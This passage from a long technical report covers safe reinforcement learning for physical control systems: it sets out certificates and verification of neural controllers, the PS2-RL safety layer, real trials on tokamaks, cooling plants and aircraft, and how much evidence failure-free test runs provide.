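| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 86% | 47% | 57% | 1.3 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 81% | 79% | 33% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 99% | 86% | 99% | −1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 68% | 98% | 1.6 |

On Point Goal, a vehicle has to reach a series of targets without touching hazards. CPO was the safest of the four, but its negative return shows that it largely failed to learn the task. SB-TRPO did the task better but broke the constraint in about a third of runs. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of SB-TRPO reaches zero cost if a zero-cost policy exists, but the proof assumes exact updates and a finite number of states. They recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

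They also tested the older methods with a cost limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the policies became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder ones, the reward rose modestly while safety clearly fell.

More recent methods have reduced violations on some tasks. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violations in 0.48% of runs on a car task, compared with 6.56% for an earlier method, while the return fell by about 7%. A rate of 0.48% is still about one run in 200, which would be unacceptable if a violation meant a collision with a person. Rates are also hard to compare across papers because difficulty levels and definitions of a violation vary.

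### Certificates for a finished policy

To guarantee every run, an engineer needs a proof about the closed loop. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable is in general NP-hard, even if the network has a single neuron. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Engineers therefore look for a certificate, a function from which safety or stability follows. If they fail to find one, the policy may still be safe.

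A barrier certificate is a function B that is non-negative at every permitted starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If the closed loop can never move from a state with B ≥ 0 to one with B < 0, the policy is safe. A barrier certificate covers the actions that the policy takes, whereas the control barrier functions that wrappers use guarantee only that some safe action exists.

The car's hand-written law, u = 0.25(d − 2) − v, has a simple certificate:

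B = 0.5(d − 2) − v

If we ignore the tenth of a second between commands, the equations of motion give dB/dt = −0.5B, so B shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. As long as B is non-negative, the car's speed is at most half its distance from the stopping mark, so it slows down as it approaches and never passes the mark. This proves the law safe at speeds up to 9 m/s when the car is 20 m from the wall. The control-invariant set from the first section allowed 14.1 m/s because it assumed full braking, which this law does not always use.

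For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which must fall at every step. An algorithm can find one by repeatedly proposing a function, searching for a counterexample and correcting the function. Suppose a policy produces the closed loop

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + x₂,  x₂′ = 0.5x₂

where the prime marks the next state. The learner proposes functions of the form V = x₁² + cx₂² and may adjust c.

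| Proposed c | Counterexample (x₁, x₂) | V before the step | V after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| 2 | none exists | | |

The first counterexample shows that c must be above 1.33, so the learner tries 1.5. The next one rules that out too. With c = 2, V falls at each step by

0.75(x₁ − ⅔x₂)² + x₂²/6

which is positive everywhere except at the operating point. This completes the proof.

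With neural networks, the same loop trains V, and often the policy too, on a growing collection of counterexamples. Sometimes no certificate exists because the policy or the chosen region is unsuitable. For example, suppose the plant is xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ and the motor's force cannot exceed 0.15. From x = 1.8, even full force leads to 1.83, so no certificate can cover that state. The engineer has to reduce the region to states below 1.5 or fit a stronger motor.

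A counterexample may lie between sampled states, so finding none among the samples is not a proof. Verifiers therefore use a procedure called branch and bound, which divides the whole region into boxes and calculates a guaranteed bound for each. If a box's bound is inconclusive, the procedure divides that box again.

Better bounds let the verifier use larger boxes. Suppose V falls by 0.1 at the centre of a box. If the only known bound is that this decrease varies by at most 2 per unit of distance, the proof covers states within 0.05 of the centre. If the rate of variation is also known to be 0.5 at the centre and to change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the proof covers states within 0.15. With six state variables, boxes three times as wide reduce the number needed by a factor of about 700.

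*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds of this kind on the second and third derivatives of a network. The method learns certificates and stabilizing controllers that allow for bounded disturbances, and a graphics processor checks many boxes at once. It worked on six simulated plants and was much faster than earlier verification methods. But the number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of state variables, and the paper describes very large plants as an unsolved problem.

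### Calculating bounds for a neural network

The difficulty of obtaining good bounds already appears in a network with two units. A common type of unit, called ReLU, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1

Both inputs are non-negative, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x in this range. Simple interval arithmetic gives a much wider range for y because it treats the two units as independent, even though both receive the same x. It bounds the first unit between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so its bounds for y are 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2.

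Linear bound propagation keeps this connection by bounding each unit with a formula in x. Here both formulas are exact, and subtracting them gives 1. If x can lie between −1 and 1, the second unit may be either on or off. A straight line can then only enclose it:

kx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

for any slope k between 0 and 1. The true range of y is now 0 to 1. With k = 0, the method gives 0 to 2, and with k = 1, it gives exactly 0 to 1. Modern verifiers adjust such slopes automatically. They can also split the problem at x = 0 and solve each half exactly, but a network with 300 undecided units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

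A well-known early test involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its original version looked up advice in a very large table. Researchers trained 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units, to reproduce the table in far less memory. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved several of the properties and found counterexamples to two.

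These proofs concerned the network's response to a single set of measurements. They did not show that two aircraft would stay apart, because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's positions, and the next piece is based on those new positions.

### From one decision to many steps

A closed-loop proof has to pass the bounds from one step to the next, so any looseness accumulates. For example, in the stable loop xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ − 0.218xₖ, with x starting between −0.1 and 0.1, the true range of x shrinks to 0.882 times its width at each step. Interval arithmetic treats the x in the plant term (1.1xₖ) and the x in the policy term (−0.218xₖ) as independent, so the range it computes grows by a factor of 1.1 + 0.218 = 1.318 at each step.

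| Steps | True range of x | Range from simple intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.028 | ±1.6 |
| 20 | ±0.0081 | ±25 |
| 50 | ±0.00019 | ±99,000 |

The interval result is correct, since the true values lie inside it, but it can no longer prove anything useful.

Looseness can also come from the shape of the bounds. Suppose a plant's motion rotates a square set of states by 45° at each step. The set never grows, but a verifier that encloses the result of each step in an upright square must make the side √2 times longer each time. After ten steps, the enclosing square is 32 times as wide as the real set.

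*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this looseness by treating the policy and plant over all steps as one calculation. Its verifier, CLIPPER, first calculates a separate box for each step. If these boxes are too loose for a proof, it uses linear bounds that keep the connection with the starting state. It can also split the problem at an undecided unit in the network or at a state partway through the run. On two test plants, allowing splits partway through the run made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

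CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition. Eight of the problems had true requirements, and CLIPPER proved six of them. In the four problems with false requirements, it only calculated the set of states that the plant could reach.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
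| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | Proved in 865 seconds |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Reachable set in 15 seconds; requirement false |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No answer |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No answer |

None of the five other verifiers in the comparison solved the quadrotor or docking problem either. The largest plants with a proof had six state variables, but the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty, since the docking problem has only four. Akinwande and colleagues state that current verifiers cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems. Verification scales much better when it covers only the network, because it doesn't have to track the plant's state.

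The proofs also cover only a fixed period. For a controller that acts ten times a second, 50 steps last five seconds. To extend such a result indefinitely, an engineer would have to show that the plant ends in a set of states it can never leave. The comparison also replaced the original plants, which move continuously, with step-by-step approximations, so the proofs apply to the approximations.

### Building the guarantee into the policy

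Another approach is to design the policy so that it is safe whatever its weights are. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents one such method, PS2-RL, which adds a final layer to the network. The layer replaces each unsafe action with the closest action that keeps a recovery possible. In effect, this moves a wrapper inside the policy, so training can account for its corrections.

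The engineer first needs a small base set of states around an operating point and a simple linear controller that provably keeps the plant inside that set. A Lyapunov function supplies the proof, which is manageable because the set can be very small. No other part of the method requires a separate safety certificate.

The algorithm then trains a backup policy to bring the plant into the base set from outside. If the plant arrives after N steps without breaking a constraint, the run scores βᴺ, where β is a discount factor below 1. Otherwise, it scores zero. With β = 0.95, arriving after 10 steps scores 0.60 and after 40 steps 0.13. The backup policy therefore learns to recover safely and quickly.

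The safe region consists of all states from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a fixed time T without breaking a constraint. It is control-invariant, because a plant that follows the backup policy for one step is still on a safe path to the base set, or already inside it. The backup policy needs no proof, because the method simulates the plant's recovery under it from the current state during operation. A bad backup policy therefore makes the safe region smaller but not unsafe.

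The main policy then trains with the final layer in place. The layer calculates how a small change in the current state would alter the simulated recovery and uses this to derive linear conditions on the action. It then solves a quadratic program to find the action closest to the network's request that meets those conditions. The solution changes smoothly enough with the requested action that the training algorithm can calculate through the layer how to adjust the network's weights. Yun and colleagues prove that every policy with this layer is safe, even before this training begins, if the plant starts inside the safe region. They also prove that the network with the layer can still approximate any continuous policy that meets the same conditions.

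They tested the method on two simulated tasks in which following the assigned path would break a constraint. A three-state vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to each side, in a lane that allowed only 1.8 m. A ten-state quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop that reached a height of 3.5 m, under a 3 m ceiling. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested each policy in 1,000 runs.

| Method | Vehicle, safe runs | Vehicle, sideways error | Quadrotor, safe runs | Quadrotor, position error |
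|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian penalty | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
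| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

PS2-RL with a learned backup followed both paths more closely than any other method that was safe in every run. Its speed error on the vehicle task was 0.80 m/s, compared with 0.43 m/s with the hand-designed backup, because the reward gave more weight to position. The high-penalty policy was also safe in all 10,000 vehicle runs, but it had no proof of safety, and the same approach failed in about one in a thousand quadrotor runs.

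Much of the improvement comes from the learned backup. On the quadrotor, it could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed backup. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. In a separate test that gave the vehicle more time to recover, the learned safe region covered 98% of the largest possible safe region on the cross-section that Yun and colleagues examined.

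The final layer is still essential after training. Without it, the trained quadrotor policy had no safe runs. When the layer was added only after training, every run was safe, but tracking errors were 41% to 45% worse. Training with the layer therefore improved performance, but the safety guarantee came from the layer itself.

The method avoids a grid over all states, so the computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the plant. In a straightforward implementation, part of the calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of state variables. The quadrotor policy took about 13 hours to train on one graphics processor and 0.62 milliseconds to choose an action. With two walls added to the ceiling, the time per action rose to 0.82 milliseconds and every run was still safe.

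The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the plant's equations exactly, or has an exact simulator that can calculate derivatives, and that there are no random disturbances. On the damp road from the previous section, the simulation would overestimate how well the car can recover, and the car could hit the wall despite the proof. The controller must also act often enough that safety at each check implies safety between checks. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware, and they leave constraints that depend on camera images and uncertain dynamics to future work.

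## What has happened when learned controllers ran real plants?

Most of the results so far came from simulations. The best-documented trials on large real plants were in fusion experiments and building cooling systems, where several learned controllers did useful work. None of the controllers in these trials was proven to keep its plant stable. The engineers relied instead on limits on the commands, conventional controllers that could take over, and plants that could survive a failure.

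The fusion trials took place on tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that use magnetic fields to hold a plasma, which is a gas so hot that its electrons separate from its atoms. Researchers run a tokamak in experiments called shots, which usually last a few seconds. A shot can end early in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Today's research tokamaks can withstand several disruptions in a session, but a few could irreversibly damage ITER, the much larger tokamak now under construction.

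### Shaping a plasma with 19 coils

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) gave a neural network direct control of the magnets in TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network read about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

A conventional plasma controller has separate loops for position, current and shape, and engineers have to rework them for each new plasma shape. With reinforcement learning, the team instead changed the reward and trained a new policy in a simulator. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

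A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better but tends to drift up or down. In the most demanding test, the drift had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected error grew by about 15% between commands, compared with 10% for the one-state plant in earlier examples. At this command rate, the discount factor of 0.99 gave little weight to anything much more than 10 milliseconds ahead. That was enough here, because an uncorrected error would grow more than a million times in 10 milliseconds, so an unstable policy would have been visible in the return almost at once.

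Each shot began under a conventional controller, which formed the plasma and handed over to the policy at a preset time. During training, a simulated run ended with a large penalty if the policy crossed a limit on a quantity such as coil current. The policy learned to respect these limits through the penalty, which makes them soft constraints. The simulator also included delays and sensor noise, and varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance from run to run.

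In the main test, the policy held the plasma for about 0.9 seconds while the targets changed. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the position of the plasma's edge, well within the team's goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Other policies produced several unusual shapes, and one kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds. Degrave and colleagues say the main advantage of learned control over conventional control is that it takes less design work. They think existing methods could probably have stabilized the double plasma too, after a great deal of engineering.

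Some quantities, such as the plasma's height relative to its width, settled slightly away from their targets. The policy had no memory, so it could not add up a small persistent error and correct for it, as standard industrial controllers do. The same effect appears in the one-state plant, which is stable with a gain of 0.218 but settles 0.85 away from its operating point under a constant unmodelled push of 0.1 per step. Degrave and colleagues suggest giving the policy a memory, but warn that it might then adapt too closely to the simulator.

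One policy also made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical drift altogether, although its reward covered only the plasma's position and current. This solution was sensible, but it would not have suited a designer who needed a tall plasma and had left that requirement out of the reward.

Two shots with the same policy went similarly until the researchers switched on extra heating in one of them. Degrave and colleagues left it to future work to analyse the policy's robustness mathematically, so the evidence for its stability comes from the shots themselves.

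Later work brought the approach to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports successful tests in high-performance plasmas and when plasmas suddenly dropped out of the high-performance state. The policies also coped with heating levels outside their training conditions.

### Avoiding a disruption

In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which lets energy escape and often causes a disruption. High pressure is good for fusion but usually makes tearing more likely. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for the DIII-D tokamak to keep the pressure high without triggering tearing.

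The policy chose the total power of the neutral beams, streams of fast atoms that heat the plasma, and one feature of the plasma's shape. Conventional software turned these choices into coil currents and individual beam powers. Physics simulations of tearing are too slow for this kind of training, so the researchers used a neural network fitted to past shots. It predicted the pressure β and the likelihood of tearing T, a number between 0 and 1, 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward was

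R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where k is a threshold that the designer chooses. With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2, the policy earns 2 points when T is 0.4 but loses 0.1 when T is 0.6. It therefore gains most by raising the pressure until T is just below the threshold.

The paper describes four shots under learned policies and two reference shots under conventional control.

| Controller | Outcome |
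|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| Learned, k = 0.2 | Instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
| Learned, k = 0.5 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
| Learned, k = 0.7 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
| Learned, with extra microwave heating | Disruption after an unrelated loss of current control |

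The policy with the most cautious threshold (k = 0.2) failed because of a protective limit. Engineers had set a minimum beam power to stop the plasma from dropping out of its high-performance state, but had not included it in training. The policy often reduced the beam power to this minimum. About 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the model predicted an instability and the policy issued a command to reduce the power further, which the limit blocked.

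The earlier evidence for training a policy together with its wrapper came from simulated drones, and these results add an example from a large machine. A limit that prevents one failure can remove the action needed to prevent another. But only one shot was run at each threshold, so the results do not establish that 0.5 is safer than 0.2.

In the shot with extra heating, the plasma current fell unexpectedly at 3.1 seconds for reasons unrelated to the policy. The predicted likelihood of tearing briefly rose above the threshold, and the policy brought it back down. The plasma later disrupted because its current, which the policy did not control, was too low. Seo and colleagues count the policy's response as evidence of robustness, which is fair for tearing, but the operator still had a disruption.

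The comparison with conventional control is encouraging but weak. The shot with k = 0.5 had a lower predicted likelihood of tearing than the reference shot that disrupted, and a higher pressure over time than the stable reference shot. Neither reference shot tested conventional feedback with a target between 1.7 and 2.3. Seo and colleagues report that nearly all the earlier shots in the session disrupted, but in some of those the instability began before the learned policy was due to take over.

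The "likelihood of tearing" is a neural network's estimate. When the researchers changed the measured electron density by 10%, the estimate changed by about 20% on average. In a check on 1,000 recorded situations, the policy reduced the estimated likelihood in 98.6% of the unstable ones. The researchers used the same network to train the policy and to produce this figure, so only the experimental shots test whether the network was right.

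### Learning from 18,000 old shots

Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, trained a control policy for the DIII-D tokamak entirely on recorded data. A plasma's rotation speed varies from its centre to its edge, and this profile affects its stability. Operators can already control the average speed, but the policy had to control the whole profile by adjusting the power and torque of the neutral beams, the gas supply and the microwave heating every 20 milliseconds.

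The records covered about 18,000 shots. Sonker and colleagues fitted 25 neural networks to them, each representing one way the machine might behave, and drew one at random for each training run. This resembles the earlier requirement that a controller should work on every system consistent with the data. But the 25 networks are only a sample of those systems, and the researchers had to assume that the real tokamak's behaviour fell within the range the networks covered.

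In simulation, nine of 12 reinforcement learning algorithms followed the target less accurately than a simpler method that imitates the recorded shots. PPO was the most accurate, but it was trained and tested on the same fitted networks, which probably gave it an advantage.

On the real machine, the PPO policy took control 1.5 seconds into the shot and adjusted the beams and gas when the target changed. The rotation moved in the right direction but stayed some distance from the target. At 4.5 seconds, the rotation near the centre suddenly jumped. The researchers checked for tearing and other known causes and found no clear evidence of them. The rotation returned towards the target about 0.7 seconds later, but the controller did not cause this, so the good match at that point is not evidence that the policy worked.

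Sonker and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the simulated and real results to the measurements. The networks had learned from smooth rotation profiles that software calculates after a shot, while the policy received noisier real-time estimates. Adding random noise to the policy's inputs during training did not remove the problem. Some microwave sources and beams also responded incorrectly during the session. The records covered more than a decade, during which engineers had upgraded the machine several times, so some of the data did not match the current machine.

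Testing on the real machine was limited, and there was no established controller for the full rotation pattern to compare with. The trial shows that a policy trained only on records can produce sensible commands on a tokamak, but not that it can hold the pattern where an operator wants it.

### Heating commands behind fixed limits

In September 2026, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced PACMAN, a common software system for running learned models on DIII-D (Nuclear News, *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026). *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's design and five experiments. Only one experiment used reinforcement learning. The others combined learned predictions with thresholds, simple feedback or predictive control.

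In the reinforcement learning experiment, the policy adjusted the microwave heating and the beam power near the plasma's centre and further out to follow a pressure target and create a zone inside the plasma that holds heat especially well. The researchers had trained it in a physics simulator, adapting a design for DEMO, a planned fusion power plant. One network classified the plasma's condition and selected one of three others to issue the commands. The system ran this 0.8-millisecond calculation every 50 milliseconds.

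gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, writes that the policy took "complete control of the heating systems". More precisely, the policy decided every heating command, but several checks stood between it and the hardware:

- Software checks the measurements for errors, such as an impossible temperature or an old timestamp. If an essential input fails, the controller sends no command.
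- If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, neither command goes through, and the system informs the operators.
- A final stage keeps each command between a fixed minimum and maximum. It covers beam power, microwave power, gas valves, mirror angles and certain coil currents.
- DIII-D's existing lower-level software applies many of the same limits again.

These checks are simpler than the wrappers described earlier because they do not predict the plasma's next state. For example, if the plant is xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ and commands are limited to between −0.15 and 0.15, the limit allows both a command of −0.15, which moves the state from 1 to 0.95, and a command of +0.15, which moves it from 1 to 1.25. A fixed limit can protect a valve or a microwave source from an extreme command, but it does not check whether a permitted command will make the plasma unstable.

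Rothstein and colleagues also point out that sending no command can sometimes be more dangerous than sending a bad one. Withholding a command is a safe fallback only if the plasma stays safe without it. They suggest that a later version could start a controlled shutdown instead, which would be closer to a true backup controller. PACMAN is too slow for some dangers, such as a vertical drift that ends the shot in less than a millisecond, so other software has to handle them.

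The paper shows the commands from one shot under the heating policy and leaves the detailed results to a separate publication. It establishes that the policy ran on time and controlled the heating within the hardware limits, but it doesn't prove anything about the plasma's stability.

Installing PACMAN with its first model took months, but adding the second took a couple of days. Rothstein told gHale that researchers could now retrain a model and install the new version the following week. This makes experiments much easier, but engineers may have only days to test each new policy, while the limits around it stay the same.

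### Cooling two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report much longer trials. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane Technologies tested a learned controller on chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of a building. The two sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

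Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 possible combinations, used a group of neural networks to predict the energy use and future sensor readings for each, and then applied two kinds of constraint. It had no separate policy network.

There were 59 constraints on the settings themselves, and the controller discarded every combination that broke one, so these held by construction. Another 24 concerned future measurements, such as a water temperature. Here the controller accepted a combination only if

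μ + ασ ≤ limit

where μ is the average prediction of the networks, σ is the spread between them and α is a number that sets the caution. For a limit of 10 °C, an average of 9.6 °C and a spread of 0.3 °C, the combination passes with α = 1 but fails with α = 2. The check is only as good as the networks, and Luo and colleagues state that they could not guarantee these constraints.

Trane's rule-based controller remained in place, and the building's management system could switch back to it. That system also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment. The learned controller retrained its networks daily on the latest data, making it one of the few real examples of learning that continued during operation. Before installing a new model, the engineers checked whether its predictions responded sensibly to changes in the settings, such as a chiller temperature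 half a degree higher.

Each trial lasted three months, with the two controllers running the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the constraints on measurements about as often as the rule-based controller, which also violated some of them. This comparison is much stronger than those from the tokamaks, because both controllers ran the same plant under similar conditions for weeks. Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand, so the energy saving at an average plant might be larger.

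The saving was largest in cool weather with low demand and smallest when it was hot and the equipment ran near full capacity. Both trials took place between seasons, so the average saving over a whole year could be different.

The trials also ran into several problems:

- **No permitted action.** Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and ruled out every combination. The engineers and building managers had to find the conflict and relax a constraint.
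- **Networks that ignored the settings.** The rule-based controller had rarely varied some settings, so its records did not show what effect they had. Early networks predicted energy use well from the weather and demand alone, but were useless for choosing settings. The team selected the inputs more carefully and eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although there was ten times as much from the old one.
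- **Faulty measurements.** Some sensors drifted, jumped or got stuck. The team discovered certain faults only through close monitoring, or because the learned controller had been "kicked out" of control.
- **Slow effects.** A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers replaced this part of the learned controller with hand-written rules.

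Barrier functions and predictive filters can also fail because no action satisfies all the constraints. On the tokamak, a limit missing from training led to a disruption within a second. In the buildings, the engineers had time to examine the constraints while the old controller could keep the water cold.

### What counts as reinforcement learning in cooling

The best-known cooling result dates from 2016, when Google reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains that people first carried out the system's recommendations, and that the system later controlled the cooling directly.

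It is disputed whether the controller in Google's data centres used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it, because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. The survey does count the trials by Luo and colleagues, who describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's. Both algorithms choose the action with the best predicted result, so the distinction between them is slight. For safety, the label matters less than whether the predictions are accurate for actions that are not in the records.

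The March 2026 survey still describes the work in the two buildings as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Other companies have reported operational systems. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) says the method reduced energy and water use in its data centres in various weather conditions. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute have launched a similar system for network equipment rooms. The same review includes real experiments that lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours.

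These results are hard to combine. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. A percentage saving depends on how well the previous controller worked, on the weather, and on whether it refers to the cooling system or the whole building.

### Chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft

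One of the longest industrial runs took place at a chemical plant in Japan. In 2022, the control-equipment maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that a policy trained by reinforcement learning had controlled a distillation column there for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because standard automatic control did not work well enough. The plant later became part of ENEOS Materials, which adopted the controller for regular use in 2023 after about a year of operation. A distillation column reacts slowly, and operators who have run it by hand can take over again.

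Aircraft leave much less time to react. Between December 2022 and September 2023, machine-learning agents, some of them trained by reinforcement learning, flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for research. The 21 test flights included mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA, the US defence research agency behind the programme, said they never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the results do not all come from the same controller.

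Two teams tested learned controllers in space in 2025. In May, the US Naval Research Laboratory used one to move an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that floats inside the International Space Station. In October, researchers from the University of Würzburg used another to turn the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen orientation. Both controllers were trained in simulation. The tests show that such a controller can work on the real machine without further training, but they were too short to show how it would behave over months in orbit.

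### How far the successes can be trusted

Published trials are a selective sample because researchers choose which experimental runs to present, and companies have little reason to announce that they switched off a disappointing controller. The number of published successes is therefore a poor guide to how often learned controllers fail. The failures that Seo and colleagues and Luo and colleagues describe are especially useful because they show how limits and policies interact when something goes wrong.

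Engineers also choose which plants to test learned controllers on. A chiller plant or distillation column changes slowly and has a trusted alternative controller. A tokamak is fast, but each shot is short and the machine can survive a disruption. The X-62A aircraft was fast and dangerous to lose, but it carried pilots who could take over. None of these cases resembles a plant that is fast, cannot tolerate a failure and has no independent fallback.

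The learned controllers have also run for only a short time. Seo and colleagues describe four shots under learned policies, two of which ended in disruptions. Even if all four were comparable, the true disruption rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. In the two building trials, the learned controller ran for roughly 90 days in total. Even with no serious failures, 90 days would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one a month. A full year without a serious failure would lower that limit to one every four months. These calculations also assume that conditions and the controller stay the same, but the controller in the buildings changed every day.

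The table compares the five trials with the most detailed accounts above.

| Trial | Protection | Time in control | Result against earlier control | What went wrong | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, plasma shape (Degrave and colleagues) | Conventional start; limits learned in training | Up to about 1 second a shot | Less design work; accuracy within the team's goals | Small lasting errors | None |
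| DIII-D, tearing (Seo and colleagues) | Conventional low-level control; minimum beam power | Seconds a shot | Avoided the disruption seen in one reference shot | Minimum power blocked a needed action; one unrelated loss of current | None |
| DIII-D, rotation (Sonker and colleagues) | DIII-D's plasma control system | Seconds, in one reported shot | No established controller for the full pattern | Lasting offset; unexplained jump; faulty equipment | None |
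| DIII-D, heating (Rothstein and colleagues) | Input checks; fixed limits on every command | Seconds, in one reported shot | Detailed results published separately | Sending no command may itself be unsafe | Command limits only |
| Two buildings, cooling (Luo and colleagues) | Constraint filter; building safety checks; rule-based fallback | Alternate days for three months at each site | About 9% and 13% less energy | No permitted action at times; sensor faults | Limits on settings only |

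## What evidence is enough to let a learned controller run?

None of the trials in the previous section ran long enough to show that serious failures are rare. If nobody has proved a policy safe, the main evidence is its test record, and a short calculation shows how strongly a record without failures supports the claim that the policy is safe.

### What failure-free runs can show

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a policy with that failure rate would very probably have failed at least once, so an engineer who saw no failures can rule it out with 95% confidence. The limit is where

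(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A thousand clean runs therefore support a failure rate below about 0.3%. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation: to rule out a failure rate of λ per hour, the engineer needs 3/λ hours without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one plant |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
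| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Aviation authorities use about one in a billion flight hours as the target rate for failures that would destroy an airliner. A thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for 342 years to demonstrate that rate. If one test run fails, the engineer needs about 1,580 runs in total, instead of 1,000, to support the 0.3% limit.

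The calculation is also valid only if the engineer chose the policy before testing it. Suppose a team trains 20 policies with different seeds, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the team then installs that policy, its clean record is very little evidence that it is safe. The team would have to test it again on new runs.

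Another assumption is that the tests match operating conditions. Suppose a driving policy fails in one run in 10,000 on dry roads and one in ten on ice. It has a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 dry-road tests. If 5% of its journeys are on ice, its real failure rate is about 0.5%, above the limit the tests appeared to support. Passing more dry-road tests would lower the calculated limit and make it more misleading. Simulated runs have the same weakness, since an error in the simulator affects all of them.

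### Choosing the runs

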